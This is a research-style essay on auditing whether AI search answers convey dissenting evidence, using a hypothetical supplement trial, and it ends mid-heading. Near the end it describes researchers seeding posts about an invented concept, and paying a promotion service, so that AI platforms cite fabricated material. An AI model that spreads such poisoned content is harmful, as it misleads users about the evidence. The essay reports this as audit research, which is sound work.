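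*WARP* (2026), a retrieval method for summarising a population's opinions, runs separate searches for positive experiences, complaints and neutral facts to recover documents that a similarity search would rank too low. For the supplement, the searches might be "trials showing benefit", "trials finding no effect" and "systematic review". This only works if the retrieval program distinguishes between such queries. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tests this by pairing queries on the same topic that ask for different perspectives, each with its own set of correct documents. An auditor with access to a system's search tool could do the same with "supplement improves sleep" and "supplement does not improve sleep". If both queries return the same ten favourable pages, the model is unlikely to state the null result unless it learned of the trial in training.

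## Measuring what readers see, read and remember

Coding shows whether an answer states that the largest trial found no effect, but not whether anyone reads the statement. That reading rate is *r* in the exposure formula, and an auditor can only get it by studying people. Researchers have several instruments for this, most of which record something other than reading:

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
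|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | The web addresses people visit in daily life, in order | What was on each page, and anything people read without clicking |
| Browser extension | The page as displayed, with scrolling, cursor movements and clicks | Phone apps, and whether the person read the text |
| Donated chat history | Real questions, follow-ups and full answers | Whether the person read the answers, and anyone unwilling to share |
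| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Understanding, and behaviour outside the laboratory |
| Survey | Habits, reasons and trust | Anything people forget or misreport |
| Recall test | What a reader can report afterwards | What the person would have read without being in a study |

The instruments that can track thousands of people mostly record clicks. Those that come closer to measuring reading are usually used with a few dozen or a few hundred people in artificial conditions.

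### What people do after seeing an AI Overview

The best-known panel study is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It followed 900 US adults who had installed an app that recorded the web addresses they visited in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the same data. The panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, for 68,879 distinct queries. Of those queries, 12,593 (18%) produced an AI Overview.

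| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

A session counted as ended when the person left the browser for at least five seconds. In most of the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a page that was not in the results.

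The app recorded the addresses of pages but not their contents, so in April the researchers used software to repeat every search, one to seven weeks after the original. (The two accounts give slightly different dates, 7–17 April and 10–11 April.) Overviews change a good deal in that time, so some visits are probably in the wrong column, which would make the difference between the columns look smaller than it was.

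The 1% is uncertain for other reasons too. The software saved only the first three sources in each Overview. If someone clicked on a fourth source, or on one that had disappeared by April, the researchers would have missed the click or put it in another category. But if a page appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the Overview.

The study is also observational. Google may be more likely to show an Overview for simple factual questions, and people who ask those may not need to click on anything. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and form of the query, and the differences remained. However, their published coefficients suggest that the difference depends heavily on the type of search. An Overview is associated with about 48% lower odds of clicking on a result for a one-word search, but only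 about 21% lower odds for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. The second figure is rough because it combines several uncertain estimates, but questions about disputed evidence look much more like the ten-word question.

The panel was large for this kind of research, but a 1% click rate across 12,593 searches amounts to only about 126 clicks on cited sources, far too few to show how often people open a scientific paper, let alone a particular trial.

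### Experiments and traffic data

Random assignment deals with the problem that searches with Overviews differ from searches without them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US Chrome users in January 2026 and had them install an extension for two weeks. The extension removed every Overview for 374 participants and moved the other results up. Another 396 used Google as normal. The rest were sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or found ways around it that the results for this group are only exploratory.

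When a search triggered an Overview, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks on outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews were hidden. The share of these searches with no outside click was 72% when Overviews were visible and 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen slightly revise the estimates to a 39.8% drop in clicks and a 34.5% increase in the share of searches without a click.

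The effect came almost entirely from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32. Overviews lower down made no difference. But Google may place Overviews differently for different kinds of question, so this doesn't prove that moving one would change people's behaviour.

The summary also reports that links inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. At 0.38 clicks per search, that is at least 3 clicks per 100 searches with an Overview, or three times Pew's rate of 1%. Both figures may be right, because the participants were fairly active desktop users and the study took place almost a year after Pew's. But Pew's method probably missed some clicks, so I would treat its figure as a low estimate.

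#### Visits to Wikipedia

Traffic data covers far more people but gives less detail about each of them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Google launched Overviews in the US in May 2024 but had not launched them in Germany or France by the end of that year. If visits in all three languages would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra fall in English is the effect of Overviews.

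Visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by about 13%. However, AI Overviews also reached other countries before the data ends in December 2024.

The evidence for a fall is convincing, but the estimate of its size is less so. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a fall of 16.5%, three times the main estimate, though over a shorter period and with a less similar audience. The main result also remains statistically significant only if the languages' trends diverged after the launch by no more than 40% (German) or 35% (French) of the largest change before it.

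### Is a click rate a measure of exposure?

All these studies were partly about publishers, who lose money when people don't visit their sites. An exposure audit is about readers, who aren't necessarily worse off when they don't visit.

Low click rates do matter if an answer cites the null trial without stating its result, because hardly anyone will then learn the result. Suppose 1,000 people see such an answer with six sources, and 1% of them open one source. If their clicks are spread evenly, about two people will open the trial. A few more may notice its title in the source list, but counting the citation as exposure would be wrong for nearly everyone else.

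Fewer clicks on ordinary results can also reduce exposure to dissent. For the yes-or-no questions that Kirsten and colleagues studied, the top ten search results usually included some disagreement. An Overview that omits the null trial therefore also makes people less likely to visit a page that mentions it.

But if the Overview does state the result, readers can learn it without clicking, and a click rate will miss nearly all of the exposure. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much this can matter. The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched its website in October and November 2024 to see either ordinary results alone or ordinary results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

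One measure was the share of readers who came across any of the most widely read news topics:

| What counts as exposure | Ordinary search | Search with AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles opened | 36.9% | 35.1% |
| Articles opened or AI answers displayed | 36.9% | 55.4% |

AI answers slightly reduced exposure when measured by clicks, but increased it by half when measured by what was on the screen. The screen measure overstates exposure because it assumes that people read every answer displayed. AI answers added 20.3 percentage points on that measure, and only 1.8 of those are needed to make up for the lower figure for articles. Exposure therefore rose if more than about 9% of the people who came across these topics only in an AI answer read it.

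The experiment measured topics rather than views, and it inferred an answer's topics from the articles the answer cited, not from its text. An answer about the supplement that cited the null trial but ignored its result would count as exposure to the trial's topic. Lee and colleagues warn that summaries covering more topics may still leave out qualifications or obscure disagreement.

#### What people say about clicking

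In its 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to original news sources. Just 4% said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, but only 9% used chatbots for news, so the chatbot figure works out to roughly four in ten of those users.

That is far above the rate at which people clicked on sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, which was a few clicks per 100 searches in the studies above. Part of the gap is real, since early users of chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and someone can "often" click through while ignoring most links. People may also remember the times they checked a source better than the times they didn't, or give the answer that sounds more responsible. Surveys are more useful for learning why people click.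 Chatbot users who click were less likely than search users to say they wanted more detail (51% versus 59%), and more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. So the few people who open the null trial may mostly be those who already doubt the answer.

### Where people look

Eye tracking comes closest to measuring reading directly. A camera records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and software matches each one to part of the page. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in Melbourne complete ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. Each results page had an AI Overview above ten ordinary results.

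Participants looked at the Overview for an average of 27.3 seconds and at the ten results together for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained nearly three times as many words. They spent 59% of viewing time on the Overview and 9% on the first ordinary result. They spent about four times as long on the part of the page visible without scrolling as on the rest.

Participants looked at the Overviews for an average of 170 milliseconds per word. Reading every word at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would take about 250 milliseconds per word, so the average participant looked long enough to read about two-thirds of the text.

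That figure can't serve as *r*, because the study recorded viewing time for the Overview as a whole and can't show which sentences people read. Attention would probably also be different for the supplement question. The researchers excluded health and politics, removed the source links and supplied the queries. Half the participants had a master's degree. Participants also knew that a camera was following their eyes, which may have made them more diligent than someone searching at home.

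An auditor can adapt the method by marking the sentence about the null trial as a separate area. If 33 of the 60 people who see the answer look at that sentence long enough to read it, the estimate of *r* is 55%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A second group should see the same sentence near the top of the answer, because the sentence's position may matter more than anything else about it.

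#### Cheaper substitutes

Some researchers track the cursor to estimate where people are looking. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* uses data from US search sessions in February and March 2026 to infer what people read and skim. The sample is very large, but people can read without moving the mouse, and phones have no cursor. Auditors should check cursor data against eye tracking on the same kind of page before relying on it.

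Browser extensions can at least record what was on the screen. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a free extension that records scrolling, clicks, the text under the cursor and the content of AI summaries on Google and Bing. It also saves a copy of each results page as the participant saw it, which avoids the main weakness of the Pew study. An auditor can use this record to check whether the sentence about the null trial came into view. A participant can't have read a sentence that never appeared on the screen, so the record gives an upper limit on *r*. The tool is designed for laboratory sessions on desktop browsers and does not yet cover assistants such as ChatGPT.

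Researchers can also ask people to save what they find useful. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), participants had ten minutes per task to bookmark relevant results, with or without an AI summary on the page. If someone bookmarks a trial that found no effect, they have at least noticed it and thought it worth keeping.

### What readers ask for and what they take away

The questions readers ask also affect which views they see. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) provided early experimental evidence of this. The study randomly assigned 115 Americans to an ordinary search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to sources. Participants researched a political question, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. All three systems used the same balanced set of documents.

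The researchers labelled each query by whether it leaned towards or against the person's existing opinion. The share leaning towards it exceeded the share leaning against it by 1.5 percentage points with ordinary search, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. Participants made about 3.5 queries each, so the difference with either chatbot comes to roughly half a query per person. Adding links had no effect.

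The effect on what people took away is less clear. The essays favoured the writer's original opinion to almost exactly the same degree in all three groups, and opinions barely changed. But when participants then read one new article on each side, chatbot users more strongly preferred the one that matched their existing opinion. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search users. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made their queries even more one-sided.

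The groups were small, the chatbot is now very old, and people may have learned to use such tools differently since. I still think the result about queries is worth acting on, because doing so takes little effort. Someone who hopes the supplement works may ask about benefits and then dosage, and never ask anything that would prompt the assistant to mention the null trial. An audit's follow-up questions should therefore include some that lean toward the claim and some that lean against it.

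#### How a one-sided answer changes opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. The summaries moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who saw one leaned further that way than about 60% of those who saw none.

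Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, though the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

This is good evidence that leaving out one side matters. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) notes that earlier research found similar effects for biased search results and featured snippets, so the effect is not specific to AI. The evidence doesn't show how readers treat a minority view when an answer includes one, because each summary emphasised only one side.

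### Testing whether readers remember the minority view

None of these experiments tested whether people remember a minority view from an answer that also gives the majority view. Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on AI in higher education, describes a study in which students who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

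A recall test for the supplement could have three groups. One sees an answer without the null trial, one sees the trial in the second sentence, and one sees it in the last. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, everyone answers three questions in this order:

1. What has research found about this supplement?
2. Did any trial find that it had no effect?
3. Out of 100 sleep specialists, how many doubt that it works?

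The open question has to come first because the other questions reveal the answer. It is also the hardest, so it will produce the lowest figure.

Some people will guess, so the study needs a group that never saw the trial. Suppose 20% of that group answer "yes" to the second question, compared with 44% of those who saw the trial in the last sentence. If people who don't remember the trial guess "yes" equally often in both groups, the share who learned about it is (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 30%, so reporting 44% would overstate that share by almost half.

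The third question tests whether people give the view about the right weight. In the running example, the correct answer is 20. A reader who remembers the trial but says 50 has learned about the disagreement but overestimated its size, which is the false-balance problem that Koehler found. To test this properly, the answers that mention the trial should also say how many specialists doubt the supplement.

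About 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40%. Repeating the questions a week later would show how much participants still remember, but some will not come back, and the first test will have reminded the others of the trial. It is better to give the later test to people who did not take the first.

A recall rate differs from *r* because people forget some of what they read. They also read more carefully when they expect questions. Researchers can reduce this second problem by giving participants a practical task, such as deciding what to recommend to a relative, and not mentioning the test until they have finished.

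### Getting data by law or agreement

The companies that run these systems could answer some of these questions much more easily than outsiders. Their logs may record how often an answer appeared and how many people expanded it or opened each source. None of the behavioural studies above relied on a legal right to such logs. Pew used a commercial panel, Agarwal and Sen had their participants' consent, and Lee and colleagues had the newspaper's cooperation.

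If a company cooperates, researchers can run experiments on a real product, but the company can refuse, and the results may apply only to its own site. Public data has other limitations. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines but withholds monthly counts below ten, so articles about little-known research are the most likely to be missing from the data.

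The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Article 40(12), researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. Detailed rules for the second route took effect in October 2025.

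Google Search and Bing have been designated since 2023. AI Overviews are part of Google's results page, so a request about Google Search could reasonably include them. Stand-alone assistants are a more complicated case. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, but a service's duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation. An auditor should check the Commission's current list before planning a study around these rules.

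The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to public health. A question about whether people see evidence that a medicine doesn't work would probably fit better than a general question about diversity. The request should also be narrow. For 200 listed questions, an auditor might ask how many times an Overview appeared, what share of users expanded it, and how many clicks each source received. Such a request is easier to defend because these totals reveal little about individuals. The company can still ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

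Data donation doesn't need the company's agreement. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT lets users export their conversations. Participants can download their history, delete anything private and give the rest to researchers. This is probably the best way to learn how people phrase questions and what they ask next, though people who share their chats may differ from those who don't.

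Donated conversations are much less useful for a single dissenting finding. If 500 people each donate 200 conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is about the supplement, the auditor will have only ten on that topic. The auditor would do better to use the donated questions to design the audit, submit them to the assistant many times, and measure reading separately.

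## Finding why a view was lost

Suppose the null trial should appear in 95% of answers about the supplement but appears in only 5%. The cause could be a paywall, search terms that didn't cover null results, a low position in the model's list of documents, or the model leaving the trial out when it wrote the answer. A journal could remove the paywall by making the article free to read, but that wouldn't help if the model already had the article and left it out. To tell the causes apart, the auditor changes one thing at a time and checks whether the trial appears.

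### Was the omission justified?

Some omissions need no explanation. The answers were right to leave out the trial if the journal retracted it after the auditor completed the reference set, or if the question was only about which plant the supplement comes from.

Weak evidence is harder to judge. A null trial with 30 participants may deserve no more than a brief mention, but the auditor should hold favourable trials to the same standard. If an answer cites three favourable trials of that size and leaves out the null one, quality can't explain the omission.

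An assistant can also make the right omission by accident, as when it leaves out the retracted trial only because it never retrieved it. The auditor can test whether the model takes the retraction into account by giving it the trial twice, once with the retraction notice and once without. A model that presents the result as sound both times would probably repeat it whenever a search turned it up.

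### Changing one thing at a time

If the system shows which pages it retrieved and the trial is among them, the search succeeded. Otherwise the auditor needs experiments. Outside auditors cannot rearrange the documents inside a live answer engine, so in most of these experiments they send the question and a fixed set of documents to the model through its API.

| What the auditor changes | If the answer now states the null result | If it still doesn't |
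|---|---|---|
| Adds the trial to the model's documents | The trial was not reaching the model | The model leaves it out when writing |
| Replaces the abstract with the full paywalled text | The abstract lacked something the model needed | The paywall is not the only obstacle |
| Moves the trial from last place to first | Position matters | Position alone doesn't explain the loss |
| Puts a better-known publisher's name on the same text | The model relies on the name | The name alone doesn't explain the loss |
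| Asks "What have trials found?" instead of "Does it work?" | The wording affected the search or the answer | The loss doesn't depend on this wording |

The first test can divide the shortfall by cause. If the trial appears in 70% of answers when the model always receives it, about 65 of the 90 missing percentage points come from the trial not reaching the model. The other 25 come from the model leaving it out of the answer. The auditor should add the trial to the documents the system normally retrieves rather than upload it as a user, because uploading a single paper in effect asks the model to discuss it. In a comparison group, the auditor should instead add a document on an unrelated point, in case adding any document changes the answer.

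When there are two obstacles, removing only one may change nothing, so the auditor could miss both. For example, if the model has only a paper's abstract and that abstract is last in the list, providing the full text may not help, and moving the abstract to the top may not help either. Doing both might work, so the auditor should also test the most plausible changes together.

The wording test is ambiguous on a live system because rewording the question can change both which documents the system finds and how it writes the answer. Repeating the test with a fixed set of documents shows whether the wording affects how the system writes the answer.

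A model is not necessarily wrong if a name swap changes its answer, because a respected journal can deserve more weight than an unknown website. But a model that reports a sound trial only when a famous journal's name is attached will miss good work in specialist journals.

The site that hosts a text can also matter before the model reads it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* describes five pairs of articles matched in structure and length. One article in each pair was published on a site that AI platforms already cited often, and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in AI answers sooner. Five pairs is a small sample, but because the articles were matched, this is better evidence about hosts than a count of popular domains.

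### What happens when a model receives the arguments

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tests how much the arguments given to a model change the position it takes. It uses 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, such as whether to take down historic statues, with about 1,000 arguments written by people.

Each model had to choose one of two positions, first without arguments and then with them. The arguments were all for one side, three for one side and one for the other, or equal in number for both. The researchers used six neutral wordings, put the arguments in random order and ran each prompt 15 times. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues. The other four, from OpenAI and xAI, answered questions on only the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

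The models' answers usually moved towards the arguments they were given. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on the statues, but they supported removal 100% of the time when it was given only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved answers by more than 50% on at least one issue. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's answers always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when it was given only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour reduced that to 6.7%.

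Triedman and Shmatikov summarise these shifts in an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100, which counts only changes that reverse a model's usual position.

| Model | Ten most disputed issues | All 107 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 10.58 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 7.76 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.74 | 7.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.60 | 6.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.06 | 5.38 |
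| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.57 | 5.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.31 | 5.40 |
| Grok 3 mini | 5.67 | not tested |

Grok 3 moved most on the ten shared issues, scoring 39% above the median. Claude Opus 4 moved most among the models that covered all 107 issues. The scores look low partly because, under the formula, a model that always sided with whichever position had more arguments, and kept its own position when they were tied, would score at most about 33.

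But all five models tested on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not move them. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time, but its refusals on contested issues disappeared when it received arguments, even balanced ones.

For an exposure audit, the result suggests that getting a dissenting document to the model often has a large effect, but it does not show that the model's answer will mention the disagreement. A model that switched from "it works" to "it doesn't work" after reading the null trial would count as open-minded, even if its new answer left out every favourable trial. The issues tested were matters of opinion, and all nine models are now old.

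### Which evidence models find convincing

Triedman and Shmatikov also review earlier experiments on what influences a model's answers. In one from 2024, Wan and colleagues gave models competing pieces of evidence and found that relevance to the question mattered most. Triedman and Shmatikov caution that the questions were not neutral. If the finding holds, a model could favor a web page headed "Does this supplement work?" over a null trial whose abstract opens with the biology of sleep, even though the trial is much better evidence.

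Su and colleagues, also in 2024, tested models on a large set of conflicting claims. The models readily accepted outside evidence but were more likely to accept evidence that agreed with what they had learned in training. Larger models also gave more weight to evidence that came later in the input. Chen and Koudas found the opposite for citations, with ChatGPT's model citing a source more often when it came first. The two studies measured different things on different models, so an auditor should try several positions instead of assuming that first is best.

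Evidence that sways one model may not sway another. In MillStone, the effects of individual arguments had a typical correlation of 0.72 between models in the same family and 0.51 between models from different families. The effects on Gemini 2.0 Flash bore almost no resemblance to those on the other models. The auditor should therefore run these tests on the model behind the assistant, or the closest available version.

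### Paywalls, old articles and blocked tools

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on access in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*. They took a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and asked five AI tools to find those articles. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42, ChatGPT's Deep Research 40, Gemini's Deep Research 16, Anthropic's Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. Together, the tools found 57 of the 102.

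The researchers then ran the two coding agents with and without a university library login, using the same prompt:

| | Codex, no login | Codex, with login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, with login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 articles on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Share of articles from before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share of articles from 2020 onwards | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

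Before the login, the tools could not access most of the articles they missed. The login gave the agents the university's subscriptions, but it also got them past websites that had blocked automated visitors. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, yet Claude Code found none of the 11 in the set before login, because the society's website blocked its requests. Codex, which the website did not block, found eight. An auditor could separate the two effects by repeating the test on free articles, where a subscription makes no difference.

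The advantage of recent articles also has more than one cause. Without controlled logins, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. After login, the gap between the newest and the pre-2000 articles almost disappeared for Codex, so access seems to explain it there, but for Claude Code it doubled from 27 to 54 percentage points.

The format of old articles may be part of the reason. Wiley provides articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 only as scanned images, whose text a search can't match. The five tools found 2 of the 11 articles from that period in *Weather*, compared with 7 of the 11 in other journals. Searches that cover only titles, abstracts and keywords can also easily miss a dissenting result that appears only in the body of a paper. Web of Science, which works this way, returned 11 results for "Spanish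 plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

The test covered one topic, with one run per tool and condition, and only about 18 of the articles date from before 2000. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the increase from 15 articles to 79.

#### When the tools had every article

The same study also shows losses that a lack of access can't explain. Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM each received PDFs of all 102 articles and wrote a synthesis. Their instructions were not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which text, found that all three syntheses overstated the agreement in the literature, with one claiming "absolute consensus".

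Something similar happened when the tools classified the articles. All three identified the 18 that discussed the plume in depth, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as in-depth. If a tool did this with the supplement, dozens of papers that repeat "it helps with sleep" in their introductions could look like independent support, and the null trial would seem even more isolated.

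Recent articles had no general advantage at this stage. Of the 14 articles that made substantial use of the term without being mainly about it, Codex cited seven of the eight from before 2020 but only two of the six later ones. The age bias in its searches therefore probably came from searching and access rather than a preference for new work. Still, these tools may have left parts of the collection unread, so a test with only five or ten documents would better isolate what is lost in writing.

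### Websites that block AI crawlers

Publishers can also keep AI systems out deliberately. A website's robots.txt file specifies which parts of the site are open to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some websites also block their requests.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. The two groups differ greatly in what they permit, but this doesn't show what assistants' answers contain. Some of the crawlers only gather training data, and barring those doesn't necessarily remove a site from an assistant's web search.

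*Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, an analysis by the marketing software company BuzzStream, concludes that blocking doesn't prevent citations. It found that 70.6% of the leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's retrieval crawler still appeared among the cited sources. CNBC's site, which blocked it, had 1,298 citations. But the analysis doesn't compare these sites with similar ones that allowed the crawler. Blocking could have halved CNBC's citations from about 2,600, and the site would still have counted as cited.

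*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) makes a better comparison, between the change in traffic at sites that started blocking crawlers and the change at other sites. It uses archived robots.txt files and four years of traffic estimates for 8,082 news and media sites. Blocking Perplexity's crawler reduced the visits a site received from Perplexity by 46% to 48%.

This is good evidence that blocking reduces visits, provided the sites' traffic would otherwise have followed similar trends. But about half the visits remained, so a block is far from complete. The study measures visits, not citations or statements, so it can't show how many readers missed a view. The lost visits went mainly to other large sites, which puts any dissenting view that depends on small sites at a disadvantage.

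Total traffic is a less direct measure. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses a similar method and finds that publishers lost about 7% of their total traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. One possible reason is that AI systems mentioned these publishers less, so fewer people visited them directly, but the traffic data can't confirm that.

A publisher's reporting can appear in AI answers even if the publisher blocks AI crawlers. When the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools, several seemed to ignore publishers' robots.txt files, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A dissenting finding could also reach users through a news report or a free copy in a university archive. The auditor should search for these sources before concluding that a journal's block kept the finding out.

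### Do licensing deals buy prominence?

Some news publishers have deals that let AI companies use their articles. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues looked for an effect of these deals by comparing ChatGPT's web interface with its programming interface. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks.

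| | Web interface | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| welt.de and bild.de, share of references | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of welt.de | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of bild.de | 5th | 158th |
| Public broadcasters, share of sources | 34.6% | 12.2% |

Axel Springer, which owns welt.de and bild.de, has a deal with OpenAI. The abstract of *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* reports that outlets with such deals were more prominent on the web interface. This could be an effect of licensing, but the web interface also cited more popular news brands overall, and public broadcasters' share almost tripled. Axel Springer's share rose roughly sixfold, so popularity may not fully explain its increase.

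The two interfaces differ in other ways too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini did not reproduce the sources in their consumer versions. ChatGPT's relied more on manufacturers, and Gemini's more on social media and forums. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that even accuracy was 3.4% lower on average through chat interfaces. A gap in results between the two interfaces is therefore weak evidence for the effect of any one difference between them.

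Comparisons between assistants have a similar problem. The PR agency Fink & Fuchs describes a study by the German think tank Agora in which ChatGPT strongly favoured welt.de, while the other four assistants most often cited public broadcasters. The Agora researchers suggest the Axel Springer deal as one possible reason, but ChatGPT also differs from the others in its model and search system, which could explain the result too.

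The British data discussed earlier gives mixed evidence on whether licensing deals and crawler blocking explain which sources appear. ChatGPT's top source, the Guardian, has a deal with OpenAI, while the BBC, which was missing from its answers, blocks OpenAI's crawlers. However, IPPR reports that the Guardian was also Gemini's top source, in 53% of answers, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. Tobitt (2026) notes in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that the BBC was Perplexity's top news source even though it blocks Perplexity's crawler too.

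*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found news sites that blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. If such a site appears often in answers from its licensing partner's assistant but rarely in those from other assistants, the cause may be the site's blocks on the other crawlers rather than special treatment by the partner.

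A stronger test would follow publishers before and after they sign licensing deals. Suppose the newly licensed publishers' share of ChatGPT's citations rises from 4% to 10%, while the share of similar publishers without deals rises from 4% to 6%. The estimated effect of the deals is four percentage points. The auditor should run the same calculation on an assistant whose maker has no deal with these publishers. If the result is similar, the deals are probably not the cause. Even a real effect could come from access to full articles instead of a preference for partners, so the next step would be to give the model full articles from both groups.

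### When more dissent does not mean more dissenting experts

The mention rate can also rise for bad reasons. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reports that researchers put posts about an invented concept on ordinary public websites, and eight of ten AI platforms cited them within a week. The researchers then paid a promotion service, which got an invented research topic into one platform's answer about 90 minutes later. They made only one purchase, so the result shows that this can work but not how often.

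Answers were harder to influence on subjects that already had plenty of published material. Once a platform had cited the posts, it cited them in 63% of its later answers about the invented concept, and 32% of the answers repeated a distinctive claim from them. For a topic with many published opinions, the figures were 19% and 3.5%. The topic and the amount of competing material both changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference. Still, answers about a little-studied supplement may be easier to manipulate this way than answers about a common medicine.

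The auditor should therefore trace a rising count back to its evidence, and count ten posts that lead back to one study as one piece of evidence. Suppose the share of answers that report no effect rises from 5% to 25% in six months. If most of the new answers rely on recent posts that all repeat the original trial, more readers are learning about it, but the evidence and the number of dissenting specialists haven't changed. If the posts describe a second trial that doesn't exist, the answers are spreading a falsehood, and the auditor should count them separately.

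Removing the false material may not correct the answers at once. The researchers deleted their posts after 11 days, and some platforms were still citing them four days later. The auditor should therefore repeat the count some weeks after any removal or journal retraction.

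## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The audit in this section is hypothetical, including the disease and all the numbers. It follows one medical question from the first list of phrasings to the published result.

Imagine a yearly scan for healthy people over 50. In a survey of specialists, 80% recommend it and 20% think it does more harm than good, because it finds many growths that would never have caused trouble. The dissenters rely mainly on a follow-up study in which people who had the scan were as likely to die of the disease as people who didn't. The auditor puts both views and the study in the reference set. Because everyone who asks is deciding whether to have the scan, the target is for at least 95% of answers to include the dissenting view.

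### From 400 answers to one figure

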